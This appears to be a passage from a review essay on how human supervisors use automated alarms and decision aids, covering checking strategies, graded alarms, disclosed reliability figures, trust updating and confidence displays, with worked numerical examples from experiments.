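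Schuler estimates that people follow an alarm more often than they check it once alarms are right about 70% of the time. For silences, the figure is about 60%. He takes this as a sign that people check appropriately, because Wickens and Dixon found that aids also begin to help at roughly 70%. The match may well be a coincidence, since Wickens and Dixon's figure is for overall accuracy and Schuler's is for predictive value. The right point to stop checking also depends on how much effort a check takes and how serious a mistake would be.

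### The best strategy when checking is possible

Yang's rule for choosing between acting, checking and ignoring has a general form. Let p again be the probability that an alarm is true, and let k be the cost of a check that always reveals the truth. Ignoring a true alarm loses L_miss compared with acting on it, and acting on a false alarm loses L_false compared with ignoring it. The expected losses are then p × L_miss for ignoring, (1 − p) × L_false for acting, and k for checking. Checking is best when

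k / L_miss < p < 1 − k / L_false

In Schuler's illustration, L_miss and L_false are equal, and the loss from a check is a quarter of either. The supervisor should ignore alarms that are right less than 25% of the time, act at once on those that are right more than 75% of the time, and check everything in between. A supervisor who checks every alarm in the middle range will act only on the true ones, so the share of alarms they act on will equal the predictive value. An experimenter who recorded only the final action could mistake this sensible policy for probability matching.

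The range in which checking is best shrinks as the loss from a check grows. When L_miss and L_false are equal, the range vanishes once a check causes half as much loss as a mistake. Schuler estimates that checks in his drone experiment caused more loss than that, so the best policy was to follow every alarm if more than half were true and otherwise ignore them all.

Schuler gave five groups of 25 people alarms that were right 18%, 33%, 46%, 57% or 67% of the time, and let them learn the rate from the outcomes. Between the first and last quarters of the session, compliance rose from 30% to 53% in the 57% group and from 34% to 54% in the 67% group. It fell from 32% to 18% in the 33% group. These groups moved towards the best policy but were still far from it. In the last quarter, every group checked at least 40% of its alarms.

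Compliance in the 46% group moved in the wrong direction, from 15% to 29%, and this group checked more than any other. Checking so often may have been reasonable. When an alarm is about as likely to be true as false, following it and ignoring it are each wrong about half the time, so checking is most useful. If a check actually took away 2 points, about half of Schuler's estimate, and a mistake took away 5, the best policy was to check any alarm that was right between 40% and 60% of the time.

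### How reliable an aid must be to help

Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated that aids which are right less than about 70% of the time do more harm than good, and this figure has become a common rule of thumb. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) needed such a figure to judge its conflict probe, software that predicts up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft will come too close. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, therefore repeated the analysis more formally with 12 studies. They estimated that the crossover, the reliability above which an aid starts to help, is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. The evidence is thus almost as consistent with a crossover near 40% as with one near 70%.

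Even a precise figure would have been hard to apply, because the probe could pass or fail depending on how many easy cases the test included. Most pairs of aircraft never come near each other, and the probe correctly gives no alert for them. The probe's accuracy was above the confidence interval when Rein and colleagues counted a large set of these cases as correct answers, and below it when they counted none. Predictive value avoids this problem because it counts only the alerts, but they found no reliable link between it and benefit in their 12 studies.

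Wickens and Dixon also included only studies in which people could see the raw evidence. An unreliable aid can distract such people from this better source of information. The estimate therefore doesn't show how reliable an alarm has to be to help a supervisor who has no other evidence.

### Graded alarms

A yes-or-no alarm discards most of the information the detector computes. In baggage screening, for example, a bag that barely crosses the threshold gets the same flag as one that is almost certainly dangerous. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed a likelihood alarm display, which keeps some of this information. Designers of graded alarms usually keep the low threshold of an ordinary alarm and add one or more above it. A yellow light might mean that a threat is possible and a red light that it is probable.

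In the 1988 experiment, students tracked a target with a joystick while monitoring numbers with the help of a two-level or four-level alarm. Schuler reports that the four-level alarm helped only when the tracking was difficult. The experiment had roughly 8,000 trials but only six participants.

Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, found a much clearer benefit with rare events. Thirty students flew a simulated aircraft for two half-hour sessions, with a 1% chance of an engine problem in any second. An ordinary alarm sounded 100 times per session and was right 18 times. A graded alarm also sounded 100 times, giving 84 low-level alarms, of which 4 were true, and 16 high-level alarms, of which 14 were true. Participants responded by turning to a second screen to check the engines. The graded alarm raised the share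 of true alarms checked from 56% to 80% and cut the share of false alarms checked from 54% to 27%. The increase in true alarms checked was larger under heavy workload.

The scoring explains why the ordinary alarm did badly. Participants gained 3 points for checking a true alarm and fixing the problem, and lost 3 for ignoring it. They gained nothing overall for checking a false alarm, and 1 point for ignoring it. Leaving aside the time it took from flying, checking was the better choice whenever an alarm had more than a one-in-seven chance of being true. By that standard, participants should have checked every ordinary alarm, since 18% were true, but they checked only about half. With the graded alarm, they could ignore most low-level alarms and lose few points.

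Clark and Bustamante used a similar simulation with 40 students and set the probability of an engine malfunction at either 10% or 90%. The students decided more accurately which alarms to look into when the alarms were graded, especially when malfunctions were rare.

### Two, three or four levels

Balaud and Manzey (2015) argue for adding levels because more levels give more specific information. Wiczorek and colleagues tested this with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. Each student did subtractions to order chemicals while an alarm system classified 100 containers, of which 30 were faulty. A green light meant that a container was fine. After any other light, the student had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container and could not check it. Students lost two points for each needless repair or missed fault.

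The three systems had the same sensitivity (a d′ of 1.7) and raised the same 68 alerts, differing only in how they divided them into levels. Before the main session, students practised with feedback and then learned the true predictive values. The number of levels in the table includes the green light, and the counts of faulty containers follow from the predictive values.

| System | Alert | Number of alerts | Containers actually faulty | Average repairs |
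|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 68 | 29 (43%) | 38 |
| Three levels | Yellow | 52 | 15 (29%) | 12 |
| | Red | 16 | 14 (88%) | 16 |
| Four levels | Yellow | 34 | 6 (18%) | 1 |
| | Amber | 18 | 9 (50%) | 12 |
| | Red | 16 | 14 (88%) | 16 |

Because both mistakes count equally, the best policy is to repair a container only when it is more likely than not to be faulty. With two levels, this means ignoring every alert, which gives 29 errors. With three levels, it means repairing after a red light and ignoring yellow, which gives 2 + 15 = 17 errors. With four levels, the amber alerts produce 9 errors whatever the student does, so the minimum is still 17 (2 + 9 + 6). Adding a third level therefore allows the student to avoid 12 errors, but adding a fourth doesn't allow the student to avoid any more.

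Students nevertheless made significantly fewer errors with four levels than with three. Their average numbers of repairs imply about 35 errors with two levels, 22 with three and 18 with four. They made almost the same number of repairs with both graded systems (28 and 29). With three levels, 12 of these repairs were responses to yellow alerts, most of which were false. With four levels, 12 were responses to amber alerts, where a repair was as likely to be right as wrong. The fourth level made a good policy easier to follow, because an alert that is right 18% of the time is easier to ignore than one that is right 29% of the time. The fourth level did not make a better policy possible.

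The improvement came mainly from fewer needless repairs. Misses did not fall significantly. The averages imply about 13, 12 and 9 missed faults after an alert, and a larger experiment might have confirmed a small drop. But students had no scoring incentive to miss fewer faults, since the best policy with three levels misses 15. The detector also limited how much grading could reduce misses. In Bustamante and Bliss's experiment, where misses did fall, the highest level contained 14 of the 18 true alarms. Here it contained only 14 of 29, so a student who acted only on red alerts would still miss about half the faults.

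### A stricter alarm as the alternative

The students with the four-level system mostly made repairs after red and amber alerts and did nothing after yellow or green ones. Wiczorek and colleagues noticed that this amounts to using a yes-or-no alarm with a higher threshold, and wondered whether such an alarm would work just as well. *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2020) tested this in the same simulated plant by comparing the three earlier systems with a stricter two-level alarm, which sounded only when the four-level system would have shown amber or red. About 69% of its alarms were true.

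The stricter alarm gave the best results. Everyone who used it acted on every alarm and did nothing when it was silent. They missed significantly fewer faults than any other group, even though their alarm missed more than the others. The lower-threshold alarm missed fewer faults, but people who distrusted it ignored so many true alerts that they lost this benefit. The four-level system also improved overall sensitivity compared with the ordinary alarm, but the three-level system did not do so significantly.

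This result is a serious challenge to the fail-safe approach, but it depends on the penalties. Suppose a missed fault counts for ten penalty points and a needless repair for one. Someone who acted on all 68 alerts in the 2014 experiment would make 39 needless repairs, for 39 points. A stricter alarm would suppress the 34 yellow alerts, 6 of them true, and lead to at least 11 + 60 = 71 points. With a graded alarm, the supervisor still sees the yellow alerts and can act on them if the stakes require it. Zirk and colleagues add that few developers would build a system prone to misses when they could be held responsible for them, and they recommend four levels as a compromise.

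### Why a third level did not help pilots

Wickens and Colcombe also gave each pilot a three-level alert in one of the sessions. The alert turned amber, or a voice said "traffic", when another aircraft would pass three miles away, which counted as a conflict, or four miles away, which did not. They expected the third level to help pilots divide their attention, but found no general benefit. In the first experiment, tracking was slightly worse with three levels than with two. In the second, the third level made pilots detect conflicts less accurately when tracking was difficult.

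One difference from the chemical plant is that the pilots could see the traffic. A three-mile ring around their own aircraft helped them judge each case, so they depended less on the alert. Another difference is that the extra level gave the pilots one more signal to interpret but hardly made a red alert more trustworthy. In the first experiment, 78% of two-level alerts were true, compared with 81% of red alerts in the three-level version. In the second, the figures were 72% and 71%. Amber alerts were right about half the time. In the chemical plant, by contrast, dividing the alerts raised the predictive value of a red light from 43% to 88%.

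## Telling supervisors how reliable the system usually is

A security officer has some expectation of how reliable a new baggage scanner is before using it, and revises that expectation with experience. Designers can try to speed up the revision by stating how reliable the system is. Whether this works depends on how people use such figures and how well they would manage without them.

People differ widely in how reliable they expect a system to be before they use it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 American adults how likely a simulated AI assistant was to be right, then had them work with it. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation went with an estimate about 8 percentage points higher. People who scored higher on AI literacy also gave slightly higher estimates.

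### A prior worth a number of imagined trials

A simple model treats the prior as if the supervisor had already watched the system n times. Suppose the supervisor expects it to be right a share m of the time, and then sees it get s cases right in t real trials. The new estimate is:

estimate = (n × m + s) / (n + t)

This is an average of the expectation and the observed record, weighted by n and t. A large n means the supervisor is hard to persuade.

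Suppose an officer expects a scanner to classify 95% of bags correctly, but it classifies only 75% correctly. The table shows the officer's estimate if the prior counts as much as 10 imagined bags and if it counts as much as 100.

| Real bags seen | Scanner right | Prior worth 10 bags | Prior worth 100 bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 20 | 15 | 82% | 92% |
| 100 | 75 | 77% | 85% |
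| 300 | 225 | 76% | 80% |

With the stronger prior, the officer would need to see 1,900 bags before the estimate fell to 76%. The officer would also have to find out, for each bag, whether the scanner was right, which rarely happens at work.

The main argument for disclosure is that it can correct an officer's expectations before the first shift. If the officer reads that the scanner got 750 of 1,000 test bags right, and accepts that the test resembles the job, the record counts as 1,000 trials. Even with the strong prior, the officer's estimate of the scanner's accuracy then falls to 77%.

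Biswas and colleagues measured the strength of each person's prior by asking how accurate they would believe the assistant to be if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. In the model, the gap between the two answers equals 1 / (n + 1), where n is the number of trials the prior is worth, so someone who says 64% and 54% has a prior worth nine trials. Participants then saw ten real outcomes for each kind of task. Their beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the model predicted. An officer with the strong prior who moved half as far as predicted would still believe, after 100 bags, that the scanner was right 90% of the time. The prediction depends on people's answers to hypothetical questions, so part of the shortfall may have arisen because they overestimated how readily they would change their minds.

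### Why a failure counts for more than a success

Trust usually falls more after a failure than it rises after a success. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) also found this pattern when tracking trust from one interaction to the next. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which one group first received accurate advice and another received inaccurate advice. Both groups then received advice of average quality. The first group lowered the weight they gave the advice by more than the second group raised it.

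The model also predicts this apparent overreaction to failures. For the officer with the strong prior, one wrong call lowers the estimate by 0.94 percentage points and one right call raises it by 0.05. The failure counts 19 times as much because the officer expected 19 successes for every failure. To show that people overreact to failures, an experiment has to find that they lower their estimates by more than their own expectations justify.

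### Experiments on disclosure

In a study by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), as Schuler describes it, participants judged whether a target in combat was a friend or an enemy, either alone or with an aid that was 67% or 80% reliable. The aid was always right when it identified a friend, but a target it labelled "unknown" could be a friend, an enemy or neutral. Participants who knew the aid's predictive value relied on it more appropriately than those who did not.

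The figure was probably useful because "unknown" is hard to interpret. One soldier may take it to mean an enemy, and another may think it means nothing. If two-thirds of unknown targets are enemies, a soldier who fires at all of them will be wrong one time in three. The aid's overall accuracy would not show this, because it would also count the aid's identifications of friends, which were never wrong.

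In a flight simulation by Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), participants managed fuel, tracked a target and monitored aircraft systems, with automation helping on the monitoring. Schuler reports that telling them the automation's hit rate did not improve their performance. But the group without this information came from a previous study, so other differences could have hidden a benefit. A hit rate is also hard to act on, as Du and colleagues found with their drone operators.

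Experience with a system can also make a stated reliability figure unimportant. In a warehouse simulation by Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), which Schuler also describes, some participants heard that a 75% reliable aid was more or less reliable than it was. They worked with it for two or four days, and the false statements had no effect on their compliance or reliance. This suggests that a true figure would also have made little difference there.

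Schuler shows more of how this happens by comparing people who were given predictive values with people who were not. The groups ended with similar scores, but their reliance on the detector's silences changed differently during the session. The table gives the average rates in the first and last quarters of the session, for alarms that were right 67% of the time and silences that were right 75% of the time.

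| Information given | Reliance on silence | Compliance with alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28%, then 42% | 33%, then 55% |
| Percentages | 29%, then 51% | 30%, then 57% |
| Frequencies | 48%, then 54% | 27%, then 55% |

People who read the values as frequencies relied on about half of the silences from the beginning. Those who read them as percentages started at the same level as people with no information, then changed faster. They seem not to have acted on the percentages until experience had confirmed them. The uninformed group ended up following alarms more readily than silences, even though the silences were right more often. The informed groups treated the two more alike.

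These differences are only suggestive, because average reliance did not differ to a statistically significant degree and the uninformed group came from an earlier experiment on the same simulator. However, significantly more people in the frequency group relied on at least 90% of the silences.

### When reliability rises or falls

The model of imagined trials assumes that reliability stays the same. If it changes, the old trials become a burden, and a supervisor with a long memory adapts slowly. One alternative is to move the estimate by a fixed fraction, a, of each surprise:

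new estimate = old estimate + a × (outcome − old estimate)

Here the outcome is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong. More recent outcomes count more. With a = 0.05, an officer who at first estimated 95% reliability would on average lower that estimate to 82% after 20 bags from the 75% scanner, and to 75% after 100. But the estimate would keep varying by about 7 percentage points either way, even if the scanner stayed the same.

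Biswas and colleagues describe earlier studies in which recent outcomes had the most influence on people's estimates of a system's reliability, but those estimates still had not caught up with its actual reliability by the end. Schuler describes a simulated maritime task by Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) in which an aid for classifying vessels switched between 55% and 95% reliability. People who started with the poor aid were slow to use it more when it improved. Those who started with the good aid reduced their use more sharply when it got worse.

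Rittenberg and colleagues (2024) gradually changed an aid's reliability over 300 trials, from 50% to 100% for one group and from 100% to 50% for another. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) reports that trust fell in both groups. Dalhousie University's plain-language account, *Most people dont trust automation*, adds that people whose aid improved never regained their trust, even when the aid had become perfect.

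This may be less irrational than it sounds, because participants received no feedback. Holland and colleagues used a similar task, in which people judged whether an image of blue and orange squares was mostly blue or mostly orange. The ratio was 51 to 49, so people could not be sure of their own answers. They could observe only whether the aid agreed with them. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time. An aid that guesses will agree with them on 50% of the images, and a perfect aid will agree on only 70%. Someone who overestimates their own accuracy will mistake many of their disagreements with the perfect aid for errors by the aid.

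Holland and colleagues also measured dependence directly. Their 80 participants gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. Trust did not change much in either group, but dependence rose and fell with the aid's reliability. The share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer rose by roughly 10 percentage points as the aid improved and fell by roughly 15 as it got worse. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was.

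Participants could have behaved this way without noticing any change in the aid. A perfect aid contradicts people only when they are wrong, which is often when they feel unsure and are willing to change their answer. An aid that guesses also contradicts them on images they have judged correctly and with more confidence. People can therefore depend more on a more reliable aid because they have some sense of their own accuracy, even if they have learned nothing about the aid.

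Feedback did not make trust follow reliability. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, repeated the design with 80 people who learned the correct answer after every trial. Those who began with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout, and trust in both groups stayed near its starting level while reliability changed by 50 percentage points. Performance did follow reliability, but this is weak evidence that people adapted, because the performance of someone who always accepted the advice would follow it perfectly.

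Trust ratings may be the wrong thing to measure. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, performance recovered after a run of AI errors, but stated trust did not. Biswas and colleagues instead asked for the probability that the next answer would be right, and those estimates did respond to outcomes. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, 2026) also examines estimates, varying how long people use a decision aid and how noticeable its errors are. It separates sensitivity from calibration, which is useful because people may notice that one aid is better than another and still be wrong about how good either is.

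Trust can also change abruptly when a system plainly breaks. In *The Development of Overtrust*, participants imagined leaving a pet with a feeding robot during a 28-day jungle trip. Average trust rose from 5.0 to 7.2 out of 10 in the first week and to 7.8 by the third, then fell to 3.4 when the robot malfunctioned. A supervisor who counted all past days equally would have lost less trust, but a large drop is reasonable because three good weeks are weak evidence of how a robot that has just broken will perform.

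### When reliability falls without notice

Gradual decline is harder to detect than a breakdown. Tan and colleagues analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. Each person first used the aid for at least 60 trials to learn how reliable it was. In the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points, and participants pressed a "Failure" button if they thought it had declined. Tan and colleagues then estimated how large a drop would have to be for a participant to have a 50% chance of reporting it.

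After 60 trials, the drop had to be 6 or 7 percentage points. After 100, it had to be 2.5 points if the aid started at 75% reliability and 4.6 points if it started at 90%. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good start makes people dismiss early errors as chance. Their fitted model can also be used to compare how likely a typical participant was to have reported a failure by the end.

| Drop in reliability | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
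|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

The threshold was lower for the 75% aid partly because people often reported failures that had not happened. They distinguished a real drop from no drop more clearly with the 90% aid, as one would expect statistically. A fall from 90% to 85% adds five errors per hundred trials to the usual ten, and chance typically moves that count by about three. A fall from 75% to 70% also adds five errors, but to the usual 25, which chance typically moves by more than four.

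Supervisors at work would probably do worse than these participants, who knew that the aid might decline, had a button to report it and checked its individual outputs. Tan and colleagues recommend displays that summarise past performance and show trends, so that people do not have to tally scattered errors in their heads. They did not test such a display. It would need someone to establish the correct answer for at least a sample of cases, because a system cannot log errors that nobody has found.

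### When failures cluster by task

Even an accurate and up-to-date average can mislead. Suppose a scanner is right about 950 of 1,000 bags, and 40 of its 50 errors come from the 100 bags that are full of electronics. It is right about 60% of those bags and 99% of the others. An officer with time to recheck 100 bags would find about 5 errors by choosing at random and 40 by choosing the bags full of electronics, but an officer told only the 95% average would not know which to choose. The average would also fall if more passengers carried electronics, even if the scanner had not changed.

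The assistant in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Its average accuracy of 60% matched its accuracy only on travel planning. The grammar task was to say whether a sentence contained an error, so a person who always gave the opposite answer to the assistant's would have been right 70% of the time.

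Participants carried some of their impression of the assistant from one task to the next. A person whose belief about the assistant was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as an error because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict, since a person who knows only that the same assistant does both tasks may reasonably treat success at one as some evidence about the other. Even if the carry-over is reasonable, a supervisor who moves to a new task needs a reliability figure for that task at the start, before the old impression affects any decisions.

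Averages can also hide inconsistency within a single task. Suppose an AI model gets 97% of questions right on a single try. If it always failed the same few questions and always passed the rest, it would still get 97% of them right five times in a row. If its errors were independent from one try to the next, that figure would fall to 86%. The single-try score suits a supervisor who will use one answer, but it overstates how reliable the model would be if left alone with a recurring job.

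Supervisors who know the subject can sometimes tell where a system is unreliable without being told. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants gave lower trust ratings to incorrect recommendations than to correct ones before receiving any feedback on them. Trust also depended on which cases participants saw, declining over one series and staying fairly steady over another.

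The system can tell people without such knowledge how accurate it is on different kinds of cases. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people to judge from personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000. A control group worked alone, and the others saw predictions from a model that was right 80% of the time. One of these groups was also told the 80% figure, and another was told both that figure and, for each prediction, how accurate the model was on similar people. To estimate accuracy on similar people, the researchers trained a second, simpler model to find groups of people for whom the first one tended to be wrong.

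People who were told the overall figure had 32% higher odds of accepting a correct prediction than people who saw only the predictions. Their odds of accepting a wrong one were 33% higher, although this increase was not statistically significant. The figure raised their trust without helping them decide which predictions to accept. They got 79.6% of the cases right, slightly less than if they had accepted every prediction.

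The figures for similar people had a more selective effect. They more than doubled the odds that people would accept a correct prediction. When a prediction was wrong, a suitably low figure cut the odds of acceptance by 45%, but a misleadingly high one raised them by 88%. The researchers had chosen cases so that half of the wrong predictions came with misleading figures, which is a severe test. Even so, this group got 81.5% right, compared with 78% for people working alone. Another group, which saw the model's confidence in each prediction instead, did about as well, at 82.5%.

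## Showing how sure the system is about the case at hand

An officer who knows only a scanner's average accuracy cannot tell which bags to recheck. If the scanner also shows an estimated 95% probability that its result is right for one bag and 50% for the next, the officer can accept the first result and recheck the second bag. This estimate for the case at hand is called the system's confidence.

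Many classifiers get this figure by computing a probability for each possible answer and displaying the highest. Other systems base it on the quality of their inputs. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, gives the example of a satellite navigation system that bases its confidence on the number of satellites it can find, the strength of their signals and the age of its maps. Neither method guarantees that the figure equals the probability that the system is right. A navigation system with a weak signal and old maps may still give a good route.

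### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence has to be calibrated, so that outputs given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. It also has to discriminate, so that right outputs tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a standard measure for each property.

To measure calibration, they sort the outputs into groups with similar confidence. In each group, they compare the average confidence with the share of outputs that were right. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

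calibration error = sum over groups of (n_group / N) × |share right − average confidence|

Discrimination is how well the system's confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones. The score is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong output in which the right one had higher confidence, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 is perfect.

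The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A lower score is better. The table applies these measures to three imaginary scanners, each right about seven bags out of ten.

| Scanner | Confidence shown | Right | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
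|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all ten bags | 7 of 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| B | 100% on four bags | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| | 50% on six bags | 3 of 6 | | | |
| C | 99% on seven bags | 7 of 7 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| | 90% on three bags | 0 of 3 | | | |

Scanner A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence never changes, so it can't help the officer decide when to overrule it. Suppose the officer has time to open three bags. With scanner A, the officer can only choose at random and will find 0.9 errors on average. With scanner B, opening three of the bags marked 50% will reveal 1.5 errors on average. With scanner C, opening the three bags marked 90% will reveal all three errors.

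Scanner C has the worst Brier score, yet it is the most useful to an officer who knows how to read it. The score can be split into parts that explain this:

Brier score = miscalibration + overall uncertainty − separation

All three scanners are equally accurate, so each has an overall uncertainty of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its share right. Separation is the average squared gap between each group's share right and the overall 70%. Scanner B gains 0.06 from separation. Scanner C gains 0.21, the maximum, but loses 0.243 to miscalibration.

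A designer with enough past results can correct scanner C by relabelling its output, since its verdict is always wrong when it marks a bag 90%. Relabelling can't help scanner A, which gives every bag the same label. But an officer who believes scanner C's figures will see no figure below 90% and may open no bags.

### Pilots in icing conditions

The classic experiment on case-by-case confidence, McGuirl and Sarter's *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), used a neural network that helps pilots detect and deal with ice on an aircraft. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes the project behind it. The system infers ice from changes in how the aircraft handles, and turbulence can distort its estimates, so its confidence should vary from flight to flight.

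Pilots have limited evidence of their own about ice. Of 386 who answered a survey for the project, 93% said they mainly detected ice by looking for it, but they can't see the tail, and they see even less at night. They therefore have good reason to use an aid, though in an earlier experiment in the project, wrong advice led to more stalls than no advice.

McGuirl and Sarter had two groups of 15 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each in a moving simulator. One group knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other saw a continually updated display of the system's confidence. Spain (2009) reports in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* that the overall figure was 70% and the updated figure moved between 89%, 50% and 25%. According to Price, the display also showed the values from the previous four approaches.

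The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. Price reports that the pilots who knew only the overall figure made twice as many errors on the main task and were more likely to follow wrong advice, especially when they were busy.

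The display may have helped because it showed pilots on which approaches the system was likely to be right, which they could not tell from the average alone. If the three levels were accurate and averaged 70%, the system must have been at 89% on between half and 70% of the approaches. On the others, its advice was no better than chance or was probably wrong.

Confidence can also affect how a pilot should interpret a failed response. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite actions, so a failed response may mean that the diagnosis was wrong. Suppose a wrong response fails twice as often as a right one. After a failure, a pilot who was 70% confident in the advice should still think it 54% likely to be right, and might persist. A pilot who was 50% confident should lower the estimate to 33% and try the opposite action. A pilot who was 89% confident should lower it only to 80%.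 The higher rate of reversals would be expected if pilots used the figures this way, but the experiment did not test whether they did.

The display combined the current confidence with its recent history, so the comparison does not separate their effects. How much attention the display took is uncertain too. Price reports that pilots also had to watch for an equipment failure that occurred once per session, and that every pilot in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the display added no burden. Price objects, rightly it seems, that a test everyone fails cannot show whether one group had less attention to spare.

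### When confidence does not help

Price's own experiment found no difference in trust or performance between people who saw the system's confidence and people who didn't. Each participant chose a prescription drug plan with the help of a system that recommended one. The confidence displays ranged from numbers to facial expressions.

Price distinguishes tasks in which people lack data from tasks in which they lack the mental capacity to use it. The pilots could not see the tail, so any information about the ice was valuable. The shoppers had all the details of the plans but struggled to compare them, and another number would not make that easier. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a confidence figure should also save busy people effort by showing them which recommendations to check. The participants may not have used it this way, and Price suggests they may have used information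 about the system's reliability instead.

People can also follow an aid's stated confidence closely without making the best use of it. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009), 41 students looked for enemy targets in simulated radar images, each shown for one second. An aid then showed its confidence that a target was present, which was 75%, 50% or 25% and matched how often there was one. Some trials had no aid. The students answered and then learned whether they were right.

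The table gives the results for clear images, with 24 trials at each level. The last two columns compare the accuracy implied by the students' average answers with the accuracy they would have achieved by always choosing the more likely answer.

| Confidence that a target is present | Targets reported | False alarm rate | Students' accuracy | Accuracy from always choosing the likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
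| 75% | 18.4 | 63% | 70% | 75% |
| 50% | 12.5 | 40% | 62% | 50% |
| 25% | 8.2 | 26% | 70% | 75% |

Spain and Bliss conclude that the students calibrated their compliance to the system's confidence, since they reported a target in 77%, 52% and 34% of the images when the aid showed 75%, 50% and 25%. But this is close to probability matching, and it made them less accurate. At 75% and 25%, they would have done better by ignoring the image and always choosing the more likely answer. Their own judgement was useful mainly at 50%, where the aid gave them no information.

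Spain and Bliss also describe the rise in false alarms as a drawback of showing confidence. Some rise is reasonable when a target is already likely. A student who reported a target every time the aid showed 75% would have had a false alarm rate of 100% but would still have been right more often than the actual students were. The extra false alarms would still matter if acting on one meant firing a weapon.

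The name of the aid also influenced how people used its confidence. Half the students worked with an "expert" system and half with an obsolete "novice" one, but the two gave equally accurate figures. When the images were poor and the aid showed 75%, students reported 20.3 targets with the expert system and 17.8 with the novice one.

Spain ran a similar experiment with 115 people and found that they trusted the aid inappropriately when its confidence was low. They seemed to treat low confidence as a sign that the aid performed poorly. But a 25% probability of a target is as useful as a 75% one, because it means there is probably no target. A designer could avoid this confusion by displaying the probability of the more likely answer, which in this case would be a 75% probability of no target.

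### When people and the system find the same cases hard

Even people who read a system's confidence correctly benefit only if they have something better to rely on when that confidence is low. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this with 72 people who predicted incomes from personal details. Working alone, people and the model predicted about equally well. Participants made their own prediction and could then switch to the model's.

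Showing the model's confidence improved the calibration of trust, since people followed its predictions more readily when confidence was high, but their decisions did not become more accurate. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy explain that the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so when low confidence led people to reject a prediction, their own judgement was also weak.

The benefit of showing a model's confidence can depend on how well the person handles the cases the model is unsure about. In a made-up example, a model is confident about 60 cases out of 100 and gets 95% of them right. It is unsure about the other 40 and gets 60% of those right, so on its own it gets 81 right. A person follows it on the confident cases and decides the unsure ones alone. The pair gets 91 right if the person is right about 85% of the unsure cases, but only 79, slightly fewer than the model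 alone, if the person is right about 55% of them. The confidence figures and the person's trust in the model are the same in both versions.

An officer who can open a bag is more like the second person, since opening it provides evidence the scanner lacks. An officer who can only look at the same X-ray image may be more like the first. An organisation would therefore benefit from measuring how accurate its supervisors are on the cases where the system is unsure before asking them to take over those cases.

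### Learning to correct misleading confidence

Confidence that is too high encourages people to accept wrong outputs, and confidence that is too low encourages them to reject right ones. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether supervisors can learn to correct for this. In the experiment, 200 people watched an animation of coloured dots for one second. They then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence was informative.

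The AI was right half the time in every group, but the groups differed in how its confidence related to whether it was right. Participants had to discover that relationship from feedback after each of 50 trials.

| AI's confidence | Typical value when right | Typical value when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
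| Too high | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

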